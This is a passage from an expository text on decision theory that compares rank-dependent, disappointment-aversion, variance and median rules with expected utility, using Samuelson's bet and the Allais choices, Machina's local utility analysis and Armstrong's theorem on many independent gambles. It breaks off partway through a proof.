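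The economist John Quiggin found a better method in 1982, the rank-dependent rule, which applies r to the chance of getting at least a given utility. The later, cumulative version of prospect theory adopted it. With the utilities in the lottery arranged from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, the score is

V = u₁ + r(P(U ≥ u₂))(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(U ≥ uₙ))(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. If r is convex, the agent gives proportionally less weight to less likely improvements, so it is cautious. As long as r increases throughout, raising the chance of reaching any level raises r, so the rule respects dominance. *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker, 1994) settled some doubts about the original mathematics with a minor change to Quiggin's axioms.

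Buchak, who gave the rule its best-known philosophical defence, calls it risk-weighted expected utility. She holds that an agent's utilities and probabilities do not determine what it should prefer, because it must also decide how much weight to give worse possibilities relative to better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to dividing goods among the people one might turn out to be. An agent can care more about its unluckier possible selves without misjudging how likely they are.

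Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², which has a simple interpretation. Draw from the lottery twice, independently, and keep the worse result. The chance that the worse result reaches a given level is the chance that both draws reach it, which is p². The rule therefore scores a lottery at the expected value of the worse of two draws. In Samuelson's bet, the worse draw is 200 only if both draws win, which has a probability of 1/4, so the score is

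¼ × 200 + ¾ × (−100) = −25.

The worse of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, so this rule is the same as the one described above, the mean minus half the average gap between two draws. Scoring a long series of bets requires only the distribution of the total. If that distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is μ − σ/√π, or about μ − 0.56σ.

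The p² rule produces the Allais pattern. The sure million scores 1. In 1B, the chance of getting at least a million is 0.99 and the chance of five million is 0.10, so the score is 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. In the second decision, 2A scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and 2B scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. With these utilities, r(p) = pˣ gives the pattern for any x from about 1.76 to 7.27. With x = 2, five million can be worth anything from 1.21 to 2.99 times as much as one million, a far wider range than the standard-deviation rule allows.

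Rank-dependent rules keep a weaker form of independence that depends on the order of the outcomes. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, explain it by dividing the Allais lotteries into 100 equally likely states, or tickets. Ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay five million each, and the other 89 each pay a common amount s. The gamble on the first eleven tickets is as good as some sure amount on all eleven. Independence requires that amount to be the same whatever s is. Under the p² rule, its utility is 0.95 when s is a million and 1.65 when s is nothing. A rank-dependent rule guarantees the same amount only if changing s leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged. Lowering s from a million to nothing moves it from the middle of that order to the bottom, so the weaker axiom allows the Allais choices.

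People also make some choices that even the weaker axiom rules out. Honda and Sun compare a 10% chance of $150 with a 5% chance of $100 plus a 5% chance of $200, with a 90% chance of $0 in both lotteries. Then they raise the $0 payoff to $90. This doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so under any rank-dependent rule the preference must stay the same. If utility is linear in money, for example, the p² rule favours the first lottery by 0.25 in both cases. But a person might prefer the riskier lottery when disappointment is likely anyway and the safer one once $90 is guaranteed. In a laboratory experiment, Honda and Sun found violations of this kind, which neither rank-dependent utility nor cumulative prospect theory can produce.

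### Straight indifference lines that are not parallel

Independence makes indifference lines in the probability triangle straight and parallel. Another family of rules keeps them straight but lets their slopes differ. The axiom behind it, betweenness, is that if A and B are equally good, every mixture of them is just as good. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, showed that betweenness guarantees respect for dominance when combined with ordering, a continuity condition and a weak condition that better outcomes are better. Betweenness is also compatible with the Allais choices, because the lines need not be parallel.

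Dekel's construction starts from one indifference line. Pretend that all the other lines run parallel to it. An expected-utility maximiser could have those preferences, so there is a utility function that fits them and gives the right score to every lottery on the original line. Repeating this for each line gives a family of functions u(x, v), one for each score v, and the score of a lottery is the v that solves

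Σ p(x) u(x, v) = v.

The formula looks like an expectation, except that the score it defines also appears inside the utility function. Dekel wants the axiom partly for practical reasons. A player in a game who strictly dislikes mixtures may refuse to randomise, and then the game may have no equilibrium. This problem doesn't arise when players are neutral about mixing equally good options.

In an earlier special case, Chew Soo Hong's weighted utility, each outcome has a weight w(x) as well as a utility, and a lottery scores the weighted average

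Σ p(x)w(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

If bad outcomes have larger weights, the agent is cautious, and its indifference lines all spread out from a single point outside the triangle. If the weights are all equal, that point is at infinity and the lines are parallel again.

The most widely used rule in the family is Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, published in 1991. An outcome disappoints the agent if it is worse than the gamble's own score, and elates it if it is better. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, put the rule in its clearest form. The score v is the number at which

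expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment,

where elation is the amount by which the utility exceeds v, disappointment is the amount by which it falls short, and a positive β makes the agent averse to disappointment. With β = 2, Samuelson's bet gives

½(200 − v) = 3 × ½(v + 100),

so v is −25 once again. The agreement is no accident. On any even-chance bet, this rule, the p² rule and the mean minus half a standard deviation all give three quarters of the weight to the worse outcome. Observers would need other kinds of gamble to tell the three agents apart.

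Bellini and colleagues interpret the same formula in two other ways. In the first, the agent imagines an opponent who can multiply the odds of any one event by 1 + β, and values each gamble at the lowest expectation the opponent can cause. For Samuelson's bet with β = 2, the opponent changes the odds of losing from 1:1 to 3:1. In the second, which comes from reinforcement learning, a system keeps a running estimate of a reward and adjusts it more strongly after bad surprises than after good ones. The estimate settles at Gul's score instead of the mean.

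Because v appears on both sides, economists long found the rule awkward to use. *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) showed that a disappointment-averse agent behaves as if it had many utility functions, calculated the gamble's certainty equivalent under each, and used the lowest. Such an agent also satisfies a one-sided version of independence. If it finds a gamble at least as good as a sure thing, mixing both with the same third lottery never reverses that preference, because the mixing removes the appeal of certainty. If it prefers the sure thing, mixing can make it switch to the gamble, as in the Allais choices. Each of the many utility functions has a kink at the score it belongs to, so Machina's smooth approximations don't carry over directly.

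With the utilities 0, 1 and 2, however, Gul's rule needs a very large β to produce the Allais pattern. Compared with the sure million, 1B offers a 10% chance of gaining one unit of utility and a 1% chance of losing one, so the agent refuses it only if disappointment counts more than ten times as much as elation, which means a β above 9. An agent with β = 10 would value Samuelson's bet at −75 and would refuse an even chance of winning 1,000 or losing 100. At β = 2 the agent gambles in both decisions. The result depends heavily on the utilities, and β = 2 is enough if five million is worth between about 1.11 and 1.3 times as much as one million. The p² rule produces the pattern over a much wider range of utilities because it gives so little weight to a 10% chance of an improvement.

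### Quadratic rules and the median

Several of these rules have a common structure. Draw twice from the lottery, independently, give each pair of results a score φ(x, y), and take the average:

V = Σ Σ p(x)p(y)φ(x, y).

The rule now multiplies probabilities together, so it is quadratic in them. If φ is the average of the two results, V is the mean. If φ is the smaller result, V is the p² rule. If φ is the average minus (k/2)(x − y)², V is the variance rule. Under the weakened axiom, which economists call mixture symmetry, if A and B are equally good, then a mixture of 30% A and 70% B is as good as one of 70% A and 30% B. This holds because the score of a mixture is a quadratic function of the mixing probability with the same value at both ends, so its graph is symmetrical about the middle.

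A quadratic rule never ranks a lottery above one that dominates it if raising either of the two draws never lowers φ. The rule that takes the smaller of the two draws meets this condition. The variance version does not, because once one draw exceeds the other by more than 1/(2k), raising the larger draw further lowers φ.

The p² rule, the variance rule and the standard-deviation rule never rank a mixture of two equally good lotteries above the lotteries, and they often rank it below. Gul's rule ranks the mixture and the lotteries equally. The participants tested by McGranaghan and colleagues tended to prefer mixtures, so none of the four rules describes them well.

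The median rule values a gamble at the level the agent has an even chance of reaching and ignores the rest of the distribution. Samuelson's bet has no unique median, since any number from −100 to 200 would do, but a cautious convention is to use −100. With that convention, the median is a rank-dependent rule whose r jumps from 0 to 1 just above one half. An agent that follows it violates independence. It prefers a 51% chance of 10 to a sure 1. But if there is first a 10% chance that it gets nothing whichever it chooses, the options become a 45.9% chance of 10 and a 90% chance of 1, and it prefers the chance of 1.

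Yet the median also satisfies betweenness, since a mixture of two lotteries with the same median has that median too. Chew and Epstein say that the betweenness and rank-dependent families have only expected utility in common, but they require the rule to be continuous and to rank every improvement strictly higher. The median meets neither condition. It isn't continuous, because no mixture of 0 and 2 is exactly as good as 1, and it doesn't rank every improvement higher, because the agent values the free ticket at zero. The agent never prefers a dominated lottery, but it is often indifferent to a real improvement. However, it needs only the order of the outcomes, so the problem of identifying the underlying utility function doesn't arise.

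### The scores side by side

The table gives the scores on all the tests. The variance rule uses k = 1/300 for Samuelson's bet and the free ticket, and k = 0.5 for the Allais choices. A single agent can have both values if a million dollars equals 150 of the bet's payoff units.

| Rule | Samuelson's bet | 1A / 1B | 2A / 2B | 1% chance of 100 | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (expected utility) | 50 | 1 / 1.090 | 0.110 / 0.200 | 1 | Respected |
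| Mean − 0.3 standard deviations | 5 | 1 / 0.994 | 0.016 / 0.020 | −1.98 | Violated for small chances |
| Mean − 0.5 standard deviations | −25 | 1 / 0.930 | −0.046 / −0.100 | −3.97 | Violated for small chances |
| Mean − k × variance | −25 | 1 / 1.039 | 0.061 / 0.020 | 0.67 | Violated for large prizes |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | −25 | 1 / 0.990 | 0.012 / 0.020 | 0.01 | Respected |
| Gul, β = 2 | −25 | 1 / 1.025 | 0.040 / 0.071 | 0.34 | Respected |
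| Median (lower) | −100 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 | Never reversed, often ignored |

The p² rule is the only version in the table under which an agent refuses Samuelson's bet, shows the Allais pattern and accepts the free ticket. This is much of its appeal, but an exponent of 2 makes the agent strongly risk-averse. The agent turns down an even chance of losing 100 or winning 299, and it values the free ticket at a hundredth of its mean. The standard-deviation rule is a useful quick approximation when distributions are roughly symmetrical. It is less convincing as a general theory of choice, because it implies that an agent should refuse a free lottery ticket.

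### The Allais choices as part of a whole life

The p² rule's success with the Allais choices depends on treating a million dollars as a final outcome with a fixed utility. The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that it isn't one, because a person with a million dollars may still fall ill, lose the money or have a wonderful life. Even the "sure" million is therefore a gamble over ways the person's life might go.

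An expected-utility maximiser gets the same answer however finely it describes a gamble, because it can replace any gamble inside a larger one by its expected utility. A rank-dependent agent can't do this, so its answer can depend on the description. Under the p² rule, an equal chance of utility 0, 1 or 2 scores 5/9. Suppose the agent instead treats the two lower outcomes as a single outcome, an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores 1/4 on its own. The whole gamble is then a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, which scores only 4/9. Buchak accepts this, and says that the theory applies only to descriptions that include everything the agent cares about.

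Thoma and Weisberg therefore added the rest of life to the Allais lotteries by replacing each prize with a normal distribution around its old utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Under the p² rule, the sure million now scores 0.887 and 1B scores 0.900. In the second decision, 2A scores −0.079 and 2B scores −0.073. The agent chooses 1B and 2B, just as an expected-utility maximiser would. The p² rule scores an option by the average utility of the worse of two draws. Two draws from a life with a million dollars already differ by chance, so the sure option scores 0.113 below its mean. These chance differences overlap with those that the gamble creates, so 1B scores 0.190 below its mean, a penalty only 0.077 larger than the sure option's. 1B's mean is 0.09 higher, which more than makes up for the larger penalty.

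A different exponent doesn't solve the problem. With r(p) = pˣ and a standard deviation of 0.2, Thoma and Weisberg found no x that gives the Allais pattern, because any x that makes the agent cautious enough to take the sure million also makes it prefer 2A. If the standard deviation is 0.19, x has to be between 2.5 and 2.6. If it is 0.1, any x from 2.05 to almost 2.9 works, but the agent then has to be practically certain that a life without the million would turn out worse than a life with it. Even 0.2 is a favorable assumption for the theory, since it makes a million dollars worth five standard deviations of everything else that can happen to someone.

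In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) calls this an important challenge and answers it in two ways. She first questions the distributions. To most people, five million dollars is probably worth less than twice as much as one million. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, this holds for anyone who starts with less than about $340,000. Money also changes the shape of the distribution, rather than only shifting a bell curve. A million dollars makes the worst outcomes much less likely, so life with it probably goes well but has a long tail of misfortunes, while life without it is probably fine and has a long tail of lucky turns.

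The p² rule gives the Allais pattern again with a utility ratio of 1.3, strong skews in these two directions and a spread of up to 0.17. Life without the million then has a 0.3% chance of exceeding a utility of 0.5, and life with it has the same chance of falling below that level. So the theory can produce the pattern without near-certainty about how life will go. But Buchak had to choose several numbers to get this result, and she describes all such models, including her critics', as fairly speculative.

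Her other answer is that people take thought experiments at face value. Someone asked whether to divert a runaway trolley isn't supposed to propose jumping onto the track. Likewise, someone offered a sure million is supposed to treat it as something good that they will certainly get. There is some evidence that people reason this way. In experiments Kenneth MacCrimmon published in 1968, about 40% of the subjects made the Allais choices, but when they had to pick the more logical of two prepared arguments, 80% in one experiment and 50% in another picked the one supporting those choices. People also make such choices about health, which is closer to being valuable for its own sake than money is, as 14 of 38 people did in a study by Adam Oliver. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two gave reasons that fit a rival explanation based on loss aversion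 and a shifting reference point, and three mixed the two.

This second reply is more convincing. Buchak argues that her theory captures people's reasoning if they really face the simple choices, and that they are misapplying it if they face the complicated ones. Either way, the theory describes a coherent concern for the worse outcomes. But the reply concedes that an agent that follows the theory correctly has to take its whole life into account, and in Thoma and Weisberg's model that agent gambles in both decisions, as expected utility recommends.

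## Small changes: when a smooth rule looks like expected utility

Most decisions change an agent's prospects much less than Samuelson's bet or the Allais lotteries do. Buying a slightly safer car, for example, lowers the chance of dying in a crash by a fraction of a percent and changes little else. Machina proved in 1982 that an agent with a smooth evaluation rule ranks such small changes by the expectation of a utility function, even if the agent violates independence.

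### The straight-line approximation

The theorem holds because a smooth curve looks straight from close up. Machina (1985) gives the argument in three steps in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*.

1. Let V be the evaluation rule and F the distribution the agent starts from. V is smooth at F if, for any nearby distribution G, V(G) − V(F) is a linear function of the changes in probability plus an error. The error must become negligible compared with the distance between F and G as that distance shrinks.
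2. A linear function multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by some number and adds up the results. Write u(x; F) for the number that goes with outcome x. Then V(G) − V(F) is approximately the sum of u(x; F) × (change in the probability of x) over all outcomes.
3. That sum is the expectation of u(x; F) under G minus its expectation under F. So the agent welcomes a small enough change if it raises the expectation of u(x; F), and dislikes it if it lowers that expectation.

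The function u(x; F) is the local utility function at F. Adding a constant to it makes no difference, because changes in probability always sum to zero. In the probability triangle, its indifference curves are straight lines parallel to the tangent to the agent's own indifference curve at F. An expected-utility maximiser has the same local utility function at every F.

The approximation predicts the agent's choices only when the linear part is larger than the error. If two small changes have almost the same expected local utility, the error can determine which one the agent prefers, so the agent's ranking may differ from the ranking by expected local utility even very close to F.

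Smoothness should be a property of the agent's preferences, but the definition above applies to V, which is only one of the functions that represent them. For any constant c, the rule (V − c)³ ranks lotteries exactly as V does, but its slope is zero wherever V equals c, so its linear approximation there is constant and can't be used to predict choices. Allen's *Smooth preferences and the approximate expected utility hypothesis* (1987) avoids this problem by starting from the ranking itself. It shows that mild smoothness conditions on a complete and continuous ranking are enough for several local versions of expected utility. Chew, Epstein and Zilcha, in *A correspondence theorem between expected utility and smooth utility*, also define smoothness for the ranking, and prove a general theorem that translates results about expected utility into results about smooth preferences.

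### Two local utility functions

The rule that subtracts k standard deviations from the mean has a simple local utility function. Suppose the agent's prospects have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it mixes in a tiny probability ε of getting x. The mean rises by ε(x − μ) and the variance by about ε((x − μ)² − σ²). Because σ is the square root of the variance, it changes by that amount divided by 2σ. After we drop the constants, what remains is

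u(x; F) = x − k(x − μ)² / (2σ).

This is a parabola that peaks at μ + σ/k and then falls. With k = 0.5, the peak is two standard deviations above the mean, and an outcome four standard deviations above the mean is no better than the mean. The agent refuses free gains because a small chance of an outcome far above the peak adds more to the spread than to the mean.

Suppose the agent has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, so its score is −5, and someone offers it a chance of getting 100 instead. The local utility function is x − x²/40, which gives 100 a value of −150. For a 0.1% chance, the predicted fall in the score is 0.148 and the actual fall is 0.141. For a 1% chance, the predicted fall is 1.48 and the actual fall is 1.04. For a 50% chance, the predicted fall is about 74, but the score rises by about 30. The agent turns down any chance below 11.8% and accepts any above it, and a single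 local utility function can't represent that switch.

For the rank-dependent rule with r(p) = p², the slope of the local utility function at x is twice the chance of doing better than x. This is because moving a small probability ε from x to a slightly higher level raises the chance P of reaching the levels in between to P + ε, which raises its square by about 2Pε.

For Samuelson's bet, the slope is therefore 2 below −100, 1 between −100 and 200, and 0 above 200. Moving one percentage point of probability from the loss to the win should add 1 × 300 × 0.01 = 3 to the score, and it actually adds 3.03. The same shift would add only 0.63 if the chance of winning were 10%, and 5.43 if it were 90%. An expected-utility maximiser with the same underlying utility would gain 3 in all three cases.

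In both examples the underlying utility of x is x, but the local utility function is curved or bent and changes with the starting distribution, because it includes the agent's dislike of spread. So even for small changes, the agent does not maximise the mean of its underlying utility.

### From small steps to large ones

We can compare F with a distant lottery G by replacing F with G a little at a time. The local utility function at each point gives the value of the next small step, and these values add up to exactly V(G) − V(F).

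The second Allais decision illustrates this under the p² rule, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three outcomes. At 2A, an 11% chance of a million, the agent has no chance of getting more than a million, so its local utility function is flat above that level. Judged by this function alone, moving all the way to 2B would lower the score by 0.0022. But as the probability of five million grows, the function starts to slope upward above a million. After about 11% of the way, further steps towards 2B raise the score. The full move raises it by 0.0079, so the agent prefers 2B.

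When every local utility function has a certain property, the agent often has the matching property globally. Machina proved three results of this kind.

- The agent never ranks a lottery above one that dominates it if and only if every local utility function is increasing, or at least never falls. The p² rule passes this test and the standard-deviation rule fails it.
- The agent is averse to every mean-preserving spread, which moves probability outwards without changing the mean, if and only if every local utility function is concave. Both rules pass.
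- One agent is more risk-averse than another if and only if its local utility function is the more concave of the two at every distribution.

These are the usual theorems about expected utility, except that there are now many utility functions to check instead of one.

Machina also proposed, as Hypothesis II, that an agent's local utility function becomes more concave when its prospects improve in the sense of stochastic dominance. The indifference curves in the triangle then fan out, with steeper ones towards the upper left, which produces both of Allais's effects. The hypothesis also fits a problem that Uday Karmarkar found in 1974 when he measured four people's utility functions using gambles with different probabilities. For three of them, higher probabilities gave markedly higher curves, although under expected utility each person's curves should coincide.

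Hypothesis II also makes new predictions. Suppose an agent can accept a slightly higher chance of an accident in return for a slightly smaller loss if one happens. An expected-utility maximiser will accept twice as much added probability when the accident's chance is 2% as when it is 1%. An agent that satisfies Hypothesis II will accept less than twice as much. But Hypothesis II is equivalent to the common-consequence effect, the pattern in the original Allais choices, and in 2026 experiments McGranaghan and colleagues found the reverse of that effect over much of the range they tested. Hypothesis II therefore can't be a general law about people, though the theorem about small changes does not depend on it.

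### Small probabilities and small stakes

So far, "small" has meant a small change in probability. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (2015) points out that a risk can also be small in its payoffs, which is the usual sense in expected utility theory. Samuelson's bet can therefore be scaled down by a factor of 100 in two ways, both with a mean of 0.5. The agent can win 2 or lose 1 with equal chances, or it can have a 1% chance of playing the full bet.

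An agent that subtracts 0.005 times the variance accepts the miniature bet, which scores 0.489, and refuses the 1% chance of the full bet, which scores −0.749. An expected-utility maximiser might make the same choices. If the agent starts with nothing, its local utility function is x − x²/200, which predicts both choices. This function is almost the same as x for payoffs of 2 and −1, but it gives a gain of 200 a value of 0 and a loss of 100 a value of −150.

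The risk premium is the sure amount an agent would give up to avoid a gamble with a mean of zero. Economists study small stakes by asking how fast this premium shrinks when all the gamble's payoffs are multiplied by t and t goes to zero. Segal and Spivak (1990), in *First order versus second order risk aversion*, call an agent first-order risk-averse if the premium shrinks in proportion to t, and second-order risk-averse if it shrinks in proportion to t². Expected utility with a smooth utility function gives second-order risk aversion. As Epstein and Zin (1990) explain in *'First-order' risk aversion*, such a function is nearly straight over a short range, so the premium comes only from the function's curvature and is proportional to the gamble's variance.

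The difference determines whether an agent will accept a favourable bet when the stakes are low enough. Multiplying Samuelson's bet by t gives it a mean of 50t and a standard deviation of 150t. The standard-deviation rule with k = 0.5 gives it a score of 50t − 75t = −25t, which is negative at every size. The variance rule with k = 0.005 gives it a score of 50t − 112.5t², which is positive when t is below 0.44. The last column of the table gives the certainty equivalents, in underlying utility, for an expected-utility maximiser with the exponential curve that Alaoui and Penta describe, with α = 0.01.

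| Win / lose | Mean | Mean − 0.5 standard deviations | Mean − 0.005 × variance | Exponential, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 100 | 50 | −25 | −62.5 | −35.5 |
| 100 / 50 | 25 | −12.5 | −3.1 | −0.8 |
| 20 / 10 | 5 | −2.5 | 3.875 | 3.879 |
| 2 / 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.489 | 0.489 |

The p² rule and Gul's rule with β = 2 give the same scores as the standard-deviation rule. At a tenth of the original size, the variance rule gives almost the same score as the exponential expected-utility maximiser, and at a hundredth both score the bet at about 98% of its mean. Given a choice of stakes, an agent using the variance rule would play to win 44 or lose 22, while the agents in the third column would choose not to play.

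Insurance shows the same contrast. *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) notes that a first-order risk-averse agent may buy full insurance even when the price is above the expected loss, while a second-order one does so only at a fair price. Take a 10% chance of losing 1,000, which has an expected loss of 100 and a standard deviation of 300. If the insurer sells any fraction of full cover at a proportional price, the standard-deviation agent buys full cover as long as it costs less than 250. When full cover costs 150, the variance agent buys only about 94% of it, because the last bit of cover removes hardly any variance but costs as much per unit as the rest.

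An agent can be first-order risk-averse without violating independence. This happens to an expected-utility maximiser if its utility function has a kink, a point where the slope suddenly changes. A tax bracket or the option of bankruptcy could create one. But a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser is first-order risk-averse only about sure amounts at a kink, and second-order risk-averse about almost every other sure amount. Kinks therefore can't explain why an agent would refuse small favourable bets at every level of wealth.

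### Why rank-dependent rules always have kinks

Rank-dependent rules have kinks because the weight on a payoff depends on its place in the order. The p² rule gives four equally likely payoffs weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from worst to best. Suppose the two middle payoffs are equal. If one of them rises by 1, it becomes the second best, and the score rises by 3/16. If it falls by 1 instead, it becomes the second worst, and the score falls by 5/16. The slope is therefore different for increases and decreases, even though r and the underlying utility function are both smooth.

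Machina's *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries* (2000) shows that these kinks differ from those in an ordinary utility function. If both middle payoffs rise by 1, the score rises by 8/16, more than the 6/16 we get by adding the effects of raising each one alone. Under expected utility, the effects of separate changes always add up as long as each payoff moves in the same direction, even if the utility function has a kink, but they generally don't under a rank-dependent rule when payoffs are equal. Since we can split any outcome into two equal ones with smaller probabilities, every lottery with finitely many outcomes has such kinks unless r(p) = p.

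A certain outcome pays the same in every state. In an even-chance bet, the p² rule gives the worse payoff a weight of 3/4, however small the difference between the payoffs, so Samuelson's bet scores −25t at every size.

The p² rule nevertheless has a local utility function when the agent starts with nothing, with a slope of 2 for losses and 0 for gains. For a 1% chance of playing Samuelson's bet, this function predicts a score of −1, close to the actual −0.9925. But it also predicts −1 for the miniature bet, which actually scores −0.25. The approximation is accurate for a small probability of large gains or losses, but not for a large probability of small ones.

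Machina's smoothness condition, called Fréchet differentiability, requires the approximation to work in both cases. It measures the distance between two distributions by the area between their cumulative graphs, which show the chance of ending up at or below each level. By this measure, the miniature bet and the 1% chance of the full bet are both 1.5 away from having nothing. Ai (2005), in *Smooth Nonexpected Utility without State Independence*, contrasts Fréchet differentiability with a weaker condition, Gateaux differentiability, which only requires a derivative along each straight line. Rank-dependent rules with a smooth r can meet the weaker condition when the lines are mixtures. Chew Soo Hong, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that this is enough for Machina's results about dominance and risk aversion to carry over to these rules.

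The standard-deviation rule has a more severe problem at certainty, where σ is zero and the rule's local utility function requires dividing by σ. A small chance p of any prize adds to the mean in proportion to p, but to the standard deviation in proportion to √p, which is far larger when p is small, so no linear approximation is accurate there. Unlike the rank-dependent rules, this one becomes smooth as soon as the agent's prospects have some spread.

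### What smoothness assumes

Machina presented differentiability as an extremely weak assumption by the standards of economic theory, where smooth indifference curves are routine. But Safra and Segal (2001), in *On the Economic Meaning of Machina's Fréchet Differentiability Assumption*, show that a risk-averse agent with Fréchet-differentiable preferences is second-order risk-averse, so it buys full insurance only if the last unit of cover costs no more than its expected payout. Segal and Spivak (1996), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, had already traced first-order risk aversion to some local utility functions not being differentiable.

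Safra and Segal also consider an agent whose preferences never change when all payoffs rise by the same amount, or when all are multiplied by the same positive number. They prove that this agent's evaluation rule is Fréchet-differentiable only if the agent maximises expected value. This is because multiplying a mean-zero gamble by any positive number t also multiplies its risk premium by t, so the premium can be second-order only if it is zero.

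When the payoffs are amounts of underlying utility, the two properties mean that the agent's choices do not depend on the zero or the unit of its utility scale. The standard-deviation rule, the p² rule and Gul's rule all have both properties, and all three refuse Samuelson's bet at every size. The variance rule accepts the bet when it is small enough, but only because its k is tied to a particular unit. So an agent that cares about spread must either have a meaningful unit of utility, by which it can judge whether stakes are small, or reject some favourable bets however small they are. This seriously limits Machina's approach, because it doesn't fully cover the rules that behave best in other respects.

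### Measuring the distance from independence

Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, approximate expected utility differently, allowing changes of any size but limiting how badly the agent may violate the axiom.

Suppose there are finitely many prizes, and the best and worst lotteries give the best and worst prizes for sure. We can value every lottery the way the standard theory values outcomes, by finding the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a chance p of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise. For an expected-utility maximiser, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. For another agent it may differ from that average, and the largest difference over all mixtures measures how far the agent departs from the theory. An experimenter could in principle estimate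 this difference by asking people for their points of indifference.

The theorem is that if this difference is always less than ε, some expected-utility function matches the agent's value for every sure prize and is within (n − 1)ε of the agent's value for any lottery with n possible prizes. The proof builds up the lottery by mixing in one prize at a time, which takes n − 1 steps, each adding an error of less than ε. Conversely, if the agent's values are always within ε of an expected-utility function, the value of a mixture is always within 4ε of the average.

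Chambers and Echenique have a similar theorem for independence itself. Under their relaxed axiom, two equally good lotteries stay equally good after each is mixed with a third, but the two mixing proportions may differ by up to ε. The agent's values are then within N²ε of an expected-utility function, where N is the number of prizes. Whether the converse holds is an open question.

Their example is the common-ratio effect in Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries, for an agent that follows a standard version of prospect theory. Raising the 25% chance of $3,000 to 27% makes the agent prefer it to the 20% chance of $4,000, so an adjustment of 0.02 removes the inconsistency. But 0.02 applies only to these four lotteries. The theorems require an ε that works for every mixture, and it may be much larger.

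For the p² rule and the three Allais outcomes, ε is about 0.064. A million dollars for sure has a value of 0.707, because it has the same score as a 70.7% chance of five million (2 × 0.707² = 1). The largest gap between a lottery's value and the average value of its parts occurs with a 45.5% chance of five million and a 54.5% chance of one million, where the average is 0.840 but the lottery's value is 0.777. The theorem guarantees that an expected-utility function with utilities of 0, 0.707 and 1 is off by at most about 0.127, and its actual maximum error is 0.064.

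An agent that maximised this function would choose 1B over the sure million, unlike the p² agent. But the p² agent would lose very little by choosing 1B too, because it values 1B the same as a 70.4% chance of five million and the sure million the same as a 70.7% chance. More generally, if two functions never differ by more than δ, the best option according to one is at most 2δ below the best option according to the other, when both options are measured by the second function.

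The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of prizes grows. With ten prizes and an ε of 0.02, the bound from the independence theorem is 2, which is useless because all values lie between 0 and 1. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018) work from choice data, so they don't need to check every mixture. They calculate how much a person's beliefs, utilities or perceived prices would have to change for the choices to fit expected utility. In three large experiments, many people's choices were consistent with maximising some utility function but not with maximising expected utility.

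Two agents can also assign values that are close, on a scale from the worst prize to the best, and still choose differently when the stakes are small. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 10,000 units and an agent starts with 5,000. It follows the p² rule, except that it never subtracts more than 100 units from the mean. On that scale, its values are always within 0.01 of those of an agent that maximises the mean. But the p² rule subtracts only 75 units for Samuelson's bet, so the cap makes no difference, and the agent refuses the bet at its full size and at every smaller one.

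## Many independent gambles: why spread matters less in the aggregate

An agent that refuses Samuelson's bet at every size may still accept a hundred of them at once. Similarly, Stefánsson conjectures in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that most people who would buy a warranty for one laptop would skip it if they were buying a hundred. Suppose, as in the earlier insurance example, that each laptop has a 10% chance of losing the agent 1,000 units of utility, and that the laptops break down independently. The agent that subtracts half a standard deviation from the mean would again pay up to 250 to insure one laptop. For a hundred laptops, the expected loss is 10,000 and the standard deviation is 3,000, so the agent would pay at most 11,500, or 115 each. If a warranty costs 150, the agent would buy one for a single laptop but none for the hundred.

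In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Armstrong turned this effect into a theorem about agents that may violate independence.

### Two axioms in place of independence

Armstrong keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity but replaces independence with two new axioms. The underlying utility is taken as given, and c(μ) denotes a guaranteed utility of μ.

- Standard deviation bound: a narrow enough distribution is worth almost as much as its mean. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for all μ > 0, any lottery with mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ is better than c((1 − ε)μ).
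- Not risk loving: spread never makes a lottery worth more than its mean. Any lottery with mean μ > 0 is at most as good as c(μ).

Here ε is the share of the mean that the agent may subtract for risk, and δ is how narrow the distribution must be to keep the subtraction below that share. The condition is demanding mainly because the same δ must work for every μ.

Suppose the agent can accept or refuse each of n statistically independent gambles, which all have the same mean β > 0 and standard deviations below some fixed K. Armstrong's theorem is that, for any fixed share below 100%, the agent accepts at least that share of the gambles if n is large enough.

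A second theorem allows the means to differ, as long as they are all above β. The agent then accepts gambles that together make up at least 90%, or any other share below 100%, of the total mean on offer. The theorem uses the total mean rather than the number of gambles because a few gambles can account for most of the total. If one gamble has a mean of a million and ninety-nine others have a mean of 50, an agent that accepts only the big one gets 99.5% of the total mean from one of the 100 gambles.

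### The proof

1. Suppose the agent accepts every gamble. The total mean is nβ. Because the gambles are independent, their variances add up, so the total variance is below nK² and the standard deviation is below K√n.
2. Choose ε, and take the δ that goes with it. The total is narrow enough once K√n is less than δnβ, which happens when n is above (K/(δβ))². From then on, the whole package is better than a guaranteed (1 − ε)nβ.
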